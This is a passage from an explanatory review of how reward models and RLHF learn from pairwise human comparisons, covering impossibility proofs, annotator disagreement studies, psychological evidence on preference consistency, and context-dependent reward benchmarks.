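Another impossibility proof shows how large the loss can get. It uses a simplified account of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. It assumes that the predictor already has a fixed set of skills, or ways of answering, and that post-training changes only which skill it uses for which query. It also assumes that the model sorts queries into internal categories and uses the same skill for every query in a category. If the model has too few categories, some queries get a skill that suits others better.

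In this picture, choosing a skill is like an election in which the skills are the candidates and the queries are the voters. Each query's ballot ranks the skills from best answer to worst. Gölz and colleagues used similar mathematics with people as the voters, so the losses they found came from differences between people. Here, the losses occur even if a single labeller with perfect judgement supplies all the comparisons.

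In the simplest example, the model cannot tell three queries apart and has to use one skill for all of them. With round numbers, the utilities could be:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Skill B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Skill C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Skill C does well on every query and has the highest total performance, but it never comes first. RLHF follows the Borda count, which gives a skill two points for each query on which it comes first and one for each on which it comes second. It therefore picks skill A, which fails completely on the third query. Nash learning also picks skill A. Gölz and colleagues note that Nash learning corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which always elects a candidate that beats each of the others head to head, and skill A beats each of the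 others on two of the three queries.

The general theorem covers every method that learns from comparisons. For any starting model, there is some goal on which the best achievable utility exceeds what the method achieves by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This holds even if the method can request unlimited, error-free comparisons of any pair of skills on any query during training, so on-policy data cannot remove the gap.

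To see where the square root comes from, take a model with 100 skills and a single category of queries, made up of ten equal groups. Each group ranks a different skill first. The training method sees the rankings and settles on some mix of skills. Ten skills are the favourite of some group, so at least one of the ten makes up 10% of the mix or less. Now suppose that this neglected skill is worth 1 to its own group, for which all the other skills are worthless, and that every other query gets about 0.01 from any skill. These utilities are consistent with the rankings, provided that tiny differences break the ties. The trained model's average utility is then at most about

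$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$$

If the model always used the neglected skill, the average would be $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, nearly six times as high.

These goals are strange because the choice of skill hardly matters for nine queries in ten, yet the labeller still ranks all 100 skills correctly. The theorem proves that such goals exist for every model, but it doesn't show that developers often have them. Nobody knows how many skills a real language model has, so the square root can't be turned into an expected loss. The bound also weakens as a model gets better at telling queries apart, because a model that recognises medical questions, for example, can use a careful skill for them and a faster one for everything else.

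The proof also points to some remedies. Developers could tell labellers to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, which would remove the trivial preferences from the example above. This would work only for tasks where a coarse idea of success is enough. Numerical ratings are a more general remedy, and theory suggests that developers may need few of them, because the number needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of skills.

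### Whether noise reveals what is at stake

In the college example, noise in the students' choices carried some information about how much they cared, and noise in people's labels could do the same here. If people are equally sensitive to differences in utility on every prompt, and prefer a response with utility $u_1$ to one with utility $u_2$ with probability $\sigma(u_1 - u_2)$, then unlimited labels reveal differences in utility on a common scale. The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof would no longer produce the same data, and RLHF could find the best model.

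But the chance could instead be

$$\frac{u_1}{u_1 + u_2}$$

This is also a Bradley–Terry model, with each score equal to the logarithm of the utility. Two responses worth 0.8 and 0.4 would split the labels two to one, and so would two responses worth 0.08 and 0.04, although ten times as much is at stake in the first pair. Bradley–Terry training can't determine the overall level of the scores on a prompt, and under this formula that level determines how much is at stake. In the election picture, the worst-case loss then grows at least in proportion to the number of skills. This is faster than the square-root growth for error-free labels because the proof also lets some queries offer more total utility than others.

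Both formulas can fit a set of comparisons equally well, so a developer who relies on noise needs other evidence to tell which is right. Even under the favourable formula, large stakes are hard to measure. People would choose the worse response about once in 150 comparisons with a utility gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 with a gap of 10. If utility measures importance, neither formula explains why people are nearly unanimous about Whitfill and Slocum's corrected spelling mistake.

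### Backtracking and other robust strategies

The paper behind the election picture suggests that comparisons particularly harm reasoning. When a model backtracks, it stops partway through a solution, rechecks its work and sometimes starts again. This wastes time on easy problems but corrects the answer on some hard ones. Like skill C, backtracking is therefore useful across many queries but often second best on any one of them.

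DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, backtracked often on maths and logic problems, and the vast majority of its backtracking served no purpose. This suggests that the model had learned to backtrack as a general habit because it couldn't tell when backtracking was necessary. The habit seems to give some protection against errors in the reasoning. Researchers inserted the word "not" at random into the written reasoning of two related 7-billion-parameter models. The one that had learned from R1's reasoning lost almost no accuracy, while the ordinary model's accuracy fell substantially.

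They then tested whether a labeller would reward backtracking. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they picked two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both when given the labelling instructions written for InstructGPT and when briefly asked to pick the better response.

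This establishes only part of the argument. Both answers were always correct, so the test left out questions that only the backtracking answer would get right. A labeller who can spot a wrong answer would favour backtracking on those questions, and the overall result would depend on how common they are. The researchers also didn't train a model on the labels to see whether it backtracked less. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is also reasonable, and a labeller who sees only the final answer can't penalise backtracking. Still, the test shows how a series of sensible choices could discourage a useful habit. Developers would need to know already that backtracking helps before they could tell labellers to reward it.

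### Priorities that span many decisions

In both impossibility proofs, a model's value is the sum of its values on individual prompts. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that people often care about the pattern of decisions as a whole. They use "internal pluralism" for the idea that one person can hold several priorities about how an automated system should behave, each with some authority. Some priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible, are about individual cases, while others, such as proportionality between groups, cannot be judged from a single case.

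In the simplest example, a system has to allocate two equally valuable goods, one at a time, between Ann and Bob (names added). An egalitarian wants each to get one. Asked who should get the first good, the egalitarian would say Bob if the other good is going to Ann, and Ann if it is going to Bob. The question doesn't specify where the other good is going, so the two answers cancel out. The same happens for the second good.

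Now suppose that the person answering also cares slightly about family, and that Ann is a relative. If egalitarianism has 99% of the weight and family 1%, every answer still depends only on family. A standard learner would therefore give Ann both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.01, compared with 0.995 for giving one good to each. Flanigan and Si prove that the comparisons would be the same if egalitarianism had any other weight below 100%, so even a learner designed to allow for egalitarianism cannot determine its weight from them.

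Sometimes the priority affects the answers but misleads the learner. Suppose the person wants Ann to get 55% of the goods and Bob 45%, and penalises the squared distance from each target. With two goods to give out, an even split scores −0.005, giving both to Ann scores −0.405, and giving both to Bob scores −0.605. If the other good is going to Bob, choosing Ann for this one gains 0.6. If it is going to Ann, choosing Bob gains 0.4. Someone who averages the two possibilities will choose Ann both times. A learner can fit these answers perfectly by concluding that Ann should get everything, although the person prefers an even split.

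Flanigan and Si built their model around decisions such as allocating kidneys, but they argue that it also applies to language models. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot's stories to include female surgeons as often as male ones. Given two equally good stories, one with a female surgeon and one with a male surgeon, the developer has no reason to prefer either. The reward model learns to score them equally, and RLHF leaves the proportion of female surgeons where it was in the starting model. Asking the developer how much better one story is than the other wouldn't help, because neither is better.

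The proof that the priority does not show up in the comparisons assumes that people give equal weight to every way the system might handle the other cases. Real labellers may have some idea of what it usually does. If they knew that most of the chatbot's surgeons were men, they might pick the female surgeon every time. Training on a fixed set of those labels could then produce a chatbot that writes almost only about female surgeons, because the labels would stay the same after the balance had shifted.

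### Forced choices and indecision

Conflicting priorities can cause problems even in individual cases. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either your mother or 1,000 strangers. They distinguish this conflict from indifference, as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. A forced choice records a firm preference in both cases.

Indecision seems to be common, at least for hard moral choices. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should get a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the interviews. In eight of those, the signs appeared on at least two of the three decisions. Choosing between two chatbot answers is usually easier than deciding who should get a kidney.

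To see how much forced choices could distort learning, they simulated people choosing among candidates described by five features. The simulated people gave each feature a different weight, and a learner tried to recover the weights from their choices, assuming the Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, some simulated people tossed a coin, some went by their most important feature, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The learned decisions were usually good but sometimes very bad:

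| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Used their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is measured as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst options, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest such difference. Comparing the two helps in judging how much the impossibility theorems matter in practice, because a method with an alarming worst case can still make nearly the right choice most of the time. Developers of medical or safety features still have good reason to worry about the exceptions.

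Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the learner's weights were within 0.05 of the true ones after about 25 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014. Forced choices left an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people answered them exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Discarding the undecided answers left an even larger error of 0.34. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the evidence for the two options is either weak or closely balanced. Asking people which it was made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button would provide most of the benefit.

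These results assume that people report indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the button to avoid thinking. The learner also chose each question based on earlier answers, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. They expect the benefit could be smaller with randomly chosen questions. The advantage also disappeared when indecision dominated the responses.

### The case for win rate

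If comparisons can't reveal utility, a developer could stop trying to maximise it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the proper target is win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against some other model. Like Pukdee and colleagues, they begin with the comparisons themselves, and they set two conditions for any measure of a model's quality. If there is only one prompt and each model has only one response to it, the measure must rise with the chance that people prefer the model's response. If there are many prompts and responses, each prompt and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs.

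They prove that the only measures that meet both conditions have the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ comes from the model, $y_0$ comes from its opponent, and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. The average reward that RLHF maximises also fits this form, with $h$ as the log-odds, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is true.

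This is compatible with the impossibility theorems. Whitfill and Slocum agree with Zhang and Ranganath that comparisons alone measure how often people prefer something. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should ask labellers for more information, such as how much they would pay for an improvement, while Zhang and Ranganath conclude that developers should judge models by what the comparisons do measure.

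The condition about frequency is questionable because it gives a medical prompt the same weight as a spelling prompt that comes up equally often. The ordinary win rate is therefore higher for the model that makes the dangerous error. A developer can add more medical prompts to the mix, but needs another source of information to know that they matter more. Changing $h$ does not help when people are equally close to unanimous on both kinds of prompt, because $h$ depends only on the probability.

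When people are less unanimous, the choice of $h$ can decide the winner. Suppose that 99% of people prefer model A's answer on the medical prompt and 25% prefer its answer on each of the other two. A's average win rate is 49.7%, so B narrowly wins. If $h$ is the log-odds, A's total is $\ln 99 - 2\ln 3 \approx 2.4$, and A wins comfortably. Zhang and Ranganath show that every choice of $h$ leads to the same best policy when the Bradley–Terry model holds, but their result requires a policy that can give the best response to every prompt. When better answers to one prompt mean worse answers to another, a developer who adopts win rate still has to decide how much weight to give a strong majority.

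Training on fixed comparisons can also fail to improve win rate. Zhang and Ranganath point out that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, because DPO can rank the pairs in its dataset more accurately while making a worse response outside those pairs more likely. Methods that directly maximise win rate avoid this flaw in theory. But in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, these methods did worse than the theory suggested because they were hard to optimise, and how well the optimisation went predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

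## Studies of people making comparisons

The proofs assume that labellers behave in some regular way, for instance that each person's choices follow a set of scores plus random noise. Psychologists have tested such assumptions since the 1960s, mostly with gambles and consumer goods, and researchers have since tested people who label AI answers. Lambert argues that labellers' preferences drift, depend on framing, and can become intransitive when the choice is complex. The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good, but the evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences is weaker than its reputation.

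### Cycles in one person's choices

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered Harvard students five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. A shaded slice of a wheel showed each chance, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected students to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbours and the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last, which would make a cycle. He screened 18 students, kept eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and showed them every pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced the cycle.

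Something similar could happen with AI answers. A labeller might ignore a slight loss of accuracy when the less accurate answer is noticeably friendlier. A reward model trained on many such labels could then lead a chatbot to lose a little accuracy at a time, until it gives an answer that the same labeller would reject if it appeared beside the first. This contradiction would never appear in a dataset with one pair per prompt.

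Later statisticians doubted that Tversky's students had really contradicted themselves. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two gambles can easily pick the "wrong" one in 11 of 20 trials by luck. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, allowed for this and found that only one of the eight students had violated transitivity by more than chance would explain. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tested a looser idea, that a person's ranking may change from moment to moment but is always consistent at any one moment. For any three options, this requires

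$$P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) - P(a \succ c) \le 1$$

They ran a similar experiment with 18 people, and nearly everyone's choices fitted.

Even if a person's preferences are transitive at each moment, a single score may not fit their choices. Take the earlier three-way cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The left side is $2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1$, so the cycle just satisfies the inequality. One person whose mood shifts between three consistent rankings could therefore produce the same data as three people who disagree, and a reward model could not fit it.

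### What else is on the screen

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported that a third option can shift the choice between two others. Suppose one restaurant has better food and another is closer. Adding a third that is slightly farther away than the first and has slightly worse food, though still better than the second's, makes people more likely to choose the first. Psychologists call the third restaurant a decoy.

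Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, found a related reversal when they asked 647 people to choose among online sellers of a bathroom scale. With one set of rivals, 45% chose one seller and 40% chose another. With different rivals, 25% chose the first and 53% chose the second. The shares could have reversed without anyone changing their mind about the two sellers. The new rivals may have attracted people who had chosen the first, while people who had chosen one of the old rivals may have moved to the second.

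Decoy effects have also replicated poorly with realistic options. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found them when a table of numbers described the options but generally not when people saw pictures or tasted the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) reliably produced the effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it appears only if people notice that the decoy is worse and have no strong preference beforehand. Comparing two paragraphs of prose is much more like trying products than reading a table of numbers, so decoys are probably a minor problem for AI labels. They could affect only labellers who see more than two answers at once. Some of InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine, and training treats each pair from such a ranking as a separate judgement.

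A more serious problem is that a labeller sees two answers, while a user usually sees one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and another with 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |
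| People who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, so the number matters mainly when they can compare it with another, whereas anyone can recognise a torn cover. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated a set of similar experiments by Hsee and mostly got the same results.

A labeller comparing two answers may prefer one because it makes six points and the other makes four. A user who sees only the four-point answer may not miss the other two points, but will notice an awkward opening. The labeller is the better judge if one of the missing points is, say, a drug interaction that the user could not have known was left out. The user is the better judge if the extra points are padding, because the label then rewards length that the user wouldn't have wanted.

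### How often annotators agree

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators on two-way choices as low as about 65%, compared with 50% by chance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two projects that collected human judgements of chatbot answers. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

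Several different situations would produce 65% agreement between two people. In every pair, 77% of people might firmly prefer one answer and 23% the other. Or each person might be unsure, and pick the more popular answer 77% of the time. Or people might all agree on 30% of pairs and choose at random on the rest.

People agree much less often when the answers are similar. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge answers to 50 questions, with two students judging each pair in opposite orders. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the two verdicts differed 14.5% of the time. When all six answers came from one capable model, they differed 33.2% of the time, and each judgement took 10.4 minutes instead of 7.3. On-policy answers also come from one model, so comparisons of them may be harder to label consistently, though they may also be more relevant to training.

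Feng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts would have to change to give each question a consistent ranking. The average was 2.2 of 30 for the easier set and 6.5 for the harder one. Most of these changes are for the mismatched pairs, which need at least one each. Subtracting them leaves about 0.1 and 1.5 changes for cycles and other contradictions between pairs. Because the verdicts came from different students, even these remaining contradictions don't show that any individual was inconsistent.

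### What annotators disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators favoured different answers and at least one felt strongly. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The published version of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so the data available for training contained less disagreement than annotators had expressed.

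The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth of cases involved a prompt with several reasonable readings. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server's qualities and the other imitated its command line. Factual errors and broken outputs accounted for 14% and 24%.

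Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than mistakes. Their method can't quite establish this, because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers being compared and didn't ask the annotators. Two answers can differ in length without that difference causing the disagreement. An annotator who chose the shorter answer might also choose the longer one a week later.

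### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few tests of whether people repeat their choices. The researchers had people compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them returned three days later to judge the same pairs. These ten preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" labels to train and test their reward model.

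If people typically repeat 68% of their choices, they agree with themselves only slightly more often than with strangers, and lasting differences in taste would explain only a small part of the disagreement between people. But the sample is tiny, so chance alone could move the figure by about ten points either way. Participants could also call a tie the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Each person judged different questions, so the 68% can't be compared with a rate of agreement between people from the same experiment.

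Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries score chatbot answers. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first annotator had no real opinion, while the second could see the answer as either balanced or evasive. These annotators were scoring single answers, and people may be more consistent when comparing two.

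Such inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

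### When ratings and choices conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had 13 people score single answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 choose between the same answers in pairs. The two methods, which both allowed ties, gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs, usually because only one produced a tie. They produced opposite winners in 14% of the pairs.

Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, the ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time. Two majorities should agree more often than a majority and one person, so the format may still matter somewhat, but far less than 59% suggests.

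The feedback format mattered more when the researchers evaluated a model. They trained one reward model on choices between answers and another on ratings, using labels from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers side by side with a stronger model's, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated each answer alone, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. An improvement measured with comparisons may therefore look much smaller to a user who sees only one answer.

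To test whether a person's ratings and choices conflict, a study must have the same people do both. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with gambles in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). One gamble in a typical pair offered a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Of 173 people, 127 set a higher selling price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare. Random errors would have produced both kinds of reversal, so asking for a price instead of a choice must have changed what people attended to. The result shows that such conflicts can be systematic, but it doesn't show how common they are with AI answers, because the participants were pricing gambles.

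### Comparing answers to different prompts

The chosen answer in a comparison may be excellent, or only better than a terrible one. To find out which, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed annotators answers to two different prompts and asked which answer better served its own prompt. In one example, one answer suggested a bath for a scratching dog, and the other refused to give a chilli recipe. Both had lost their original comparisons, but the annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

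People and ChatGPT both labelled these pairs of answers to different prompts, and the figures here average their results. When both answers had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators didn't prefer the winner in 48% of cases. They preferred the loser in 19% and called a tie in 29%. A perfectly consistent person could also make these choices, because comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't show how they rank against answers to other prompts.

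The extra information from cross-prompt comparisons was useful in training. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on an equal mix of ordinary and cross-prompt comparisons of Reddit summaries, and another with DPO on the same total number of ordinary comparisons. The first model's win rate against the dataset's reference summaries was 4.2 percentage points higher. ChatGPT labeled the training comparisons and judged the results, so the gain might be different with human labelers and judges.

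Cross-prompt comparisons supply part of the information that Whitfill and Slocum prove is missing. They put answers to different prompts on a common scale for how well each answer does its task, but they don't measure how much each task matters. Measuring that would require asking people a different question, such as which of two improvements they would rather have. Some prompts are also hard to compare. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi.

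### Telling noise, people and context apart

Disagreement can come from noise, from stable differences between people, or from context that changes one person's answer. Collecting more labels will average out the noise if it is random. Stable differences may call for separate models or an explicit decision about whom to favour. If the cause is context, the model needs the context as input. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not.

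Asking many people once each can't separate the three. Suppose that two people agree 65% of the time and that only one cause is at work. Further questions about the same pairs would then give these rates of agreement:

| Cause | Same person again, same context | Different people, told the same context | Same person, told a different context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Stable differences | 100% | 65% | 100% |
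| Context | 100% | 100% | lower where the context matters |

Real data will mix the causes, so a study needs all three kinds of question, ideally about the same pairs. The three-day retest used the first kind, but nobody controlled what happened to participants between the two tests, so a changed answer could have been a slip or a response to new circumstances.

The study by Pitis and colleagues comes closer to the second kind. They used GPT-4 to write pairs of answers, each with two contexts that should lead to opposite choices. With the context stated, human choices matched the intended ones 95% to 97% of the time in samples of 100. This shows that context can remove nearly all disagreement when someone designs the examples for that purpose, but not how much of the 65% figure comes from missing context in ordinary data.

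The third kind of question requires the answers to stay fixed while the context changes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) does this with advertising in chatbot answers, showing the same pairs with and without a label that discloses the advertisement. If different people see each version, the average shows whether the label matters overall, but it could hide people who react in opposite ways. Random halves of the study's data correlated at about 0.97, but an average can be that reliable even when individuals disagree a great deal.

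Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both pass every test of consistency, so identifying this kind of stable difference needs another method. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the instructions, because the remedy may be clearer instructions and not a personalised model. They also suggest having annotators repeat a small share of their judgements, which would add little cost. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets rarely include two judgements of the same output by the same person, and without these nobody can work out how much of the disagreement is noise.

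## Tests that change the context and keep the answers

A reward model can score well on most benchmarks by learning which answers people like in general. Researchers can rule this out by showing the model the same two answers under two contexts that call for opposite choices. A model that ignores the context will then be right exactly half the time.

Pitis and colleagues built an early large dataset of this kind. They began with the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many comparisons of chatbot answers, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and etiquette advice that suits one country may not suit another.

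### Two sources of error

A reward model that gets such a comparison wrong may have misjudged which context the user is in, or it may have known the context and still judged badly. Pitis and colleagues separate the two. Let $\Delta_z$ be how much better the first answer is than the second in context $z$, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the share of users with prompt $x$ who are in that context. The first answer's overall advantage is then the average, $\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$. With hats marking the model's estimates, its error is at most

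$$\big|\Delta - \hat\Delta\big| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| \;+\; \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|$$

The first sum is the error in judging answers within each context, and the second is the error in inferring the context. The proof adds and subtracts $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$ and then applies the triangle inequality.

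Suppose that half the people who ask for an essay about pineapple on pizza want nutrition and half want economics. A nutritional essay is better than an economic one by 4 for the first group and worse by 4 for the second, so its average advantage is zero. A model that judges both contexts perfectly, but estimates that 80% of users want nutrition, will put the advantage at $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 4 = 2.4$. The whole error comes from inferring the context. The model's estimate is 0.3 too high for the share who want nutrition and 0.3 too low for the share who want economics, which adds $4 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.4$. If the user states the context, this error disappears.

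Pitis and colleagues conclude that if models judge well once they know the context, annotators might do more good by recording contexts than by ranking answers to ambiguous prompts. This approach has a limit, because a context could be so detailed that it names the preferred answer. Judging would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer.

The target in the bound is average utility, whereas ordinary training on mixed comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. The bound therefore applies best to a system that explicitly works out the context and then judges answers within it.

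### A pair and its reversal

The dataset contains over 20,000 labelled comparisons, arranged in pairs that share a prompt and two answers but have opposite preferences. Pitis and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the pairs for testing. They give each context in two forms, a one-line criterion and a longer scenario. In one pair, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza:

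| | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Uses verified facts about nutrition and history | Considers the economic effect on the food industry |
| Scenario | A high-school student is writing about a food controversy for a nutrition class, and the teacher expects credible nutritional information and history | A high-school student is entering a national business competition and has to analyse how a controversial product affects its industry |
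| Preferred answer | Mentions vitamin C, manganese and fibre, and credits Sam Panopoulos with creating the pizza in Canada in the 1960s | Says that the topping widens the market and raises sales, and promises to cover supply chains |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts, answers and labels for the prompts. Each answer is a single paragraph that ends with a statement of what the essay will cover, so neither is the essay the user asked for. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their design made the right choice rather easy once the context is known.

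They tested reward models and general language models, with these results (the figures are percentages of correct choices):

| | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| A 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The Mistral model after training on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

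Errors in the first column do not reflect badly on any model, because without the context nothing in the prompt or the answers determines the right choice, and no amount of training could supply it. Errors in the other two columns do, because there the model had the information it needed. Most models did worse with scenarios, which require the extra step of inferring what the person wants. The student in the business competition, for example, never explicitly asks for economics. GPT-4 Turbo missed a quarter of the scenario labels even though it had written them, perhaps because it had to score each answer separately.

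The reversals matter because they test whether a model uses the context. Preference Bench, an older dataset, also supplies a context with each comparison, but UltraRM scored 88.8% on it without the context and 91.0% with it, so a high score there is little evidence that a model uses context.

### Ignoring a stated context

Pitis and colleagues also reversed the usual criteria by telling models that the goal was to find bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with the original human labels most of the time. UltraRM still agreed with 71.9% of human votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 39.3%.

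*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar problem in a language model that judges answers against written criteria. Using 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions, the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion but left the conversation and the answer unchanged. The judge should then have reversed its verdict, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when LLaMA had.

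Training on reversals raised the Mistral model's scores. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test data, so the model could have learned GPT-4 Turbo's habits as well as the general skill. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer check because another group built it. On that benchmark, the training raised accuracy with context from 67.9% to 78.7%. The bad-examples instruction remained difficult, and the trained model still agreed with 51.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes.

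Real comparisons rarely come with a context, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess one for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two answers, its guesses raised the trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When it also saw which answer the user had picked, accuracy rose to 90.9%. That last figure is inflated, since a context written with knowledge of the vote can reveal the vote. The small gain without the vote suggests that inferring the context is the harder problem on ordinary data, though some of those users may have voted carelessly.

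In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to rank answers by any principle a developer writes down, such as avoiding jargon or showing coherent reasoning. On principles that were not in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly. The language model it was trained from scored 71.3%, and three ordinary reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was one of the four models whose consensus supplied the labels.

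However, a version that never saw the principles, in training or in testing, still scored 67.4%. Yu and colleagues had ten language models write new answers for each principle, and the stronger models probably wrote better answers regardless of the principle. The increase from 67.4% to 81.9% is therefore a better measure of what the principles contributed than the difference between 81.9% and 50%.

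### Inferring a user's preferences from past choices

A user's past choices are another source of context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of these choices, asked it to write a description of the user, and passed the description to their trained reward model. The model's average accuracy on new comparisons rose with the number of choices:

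| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

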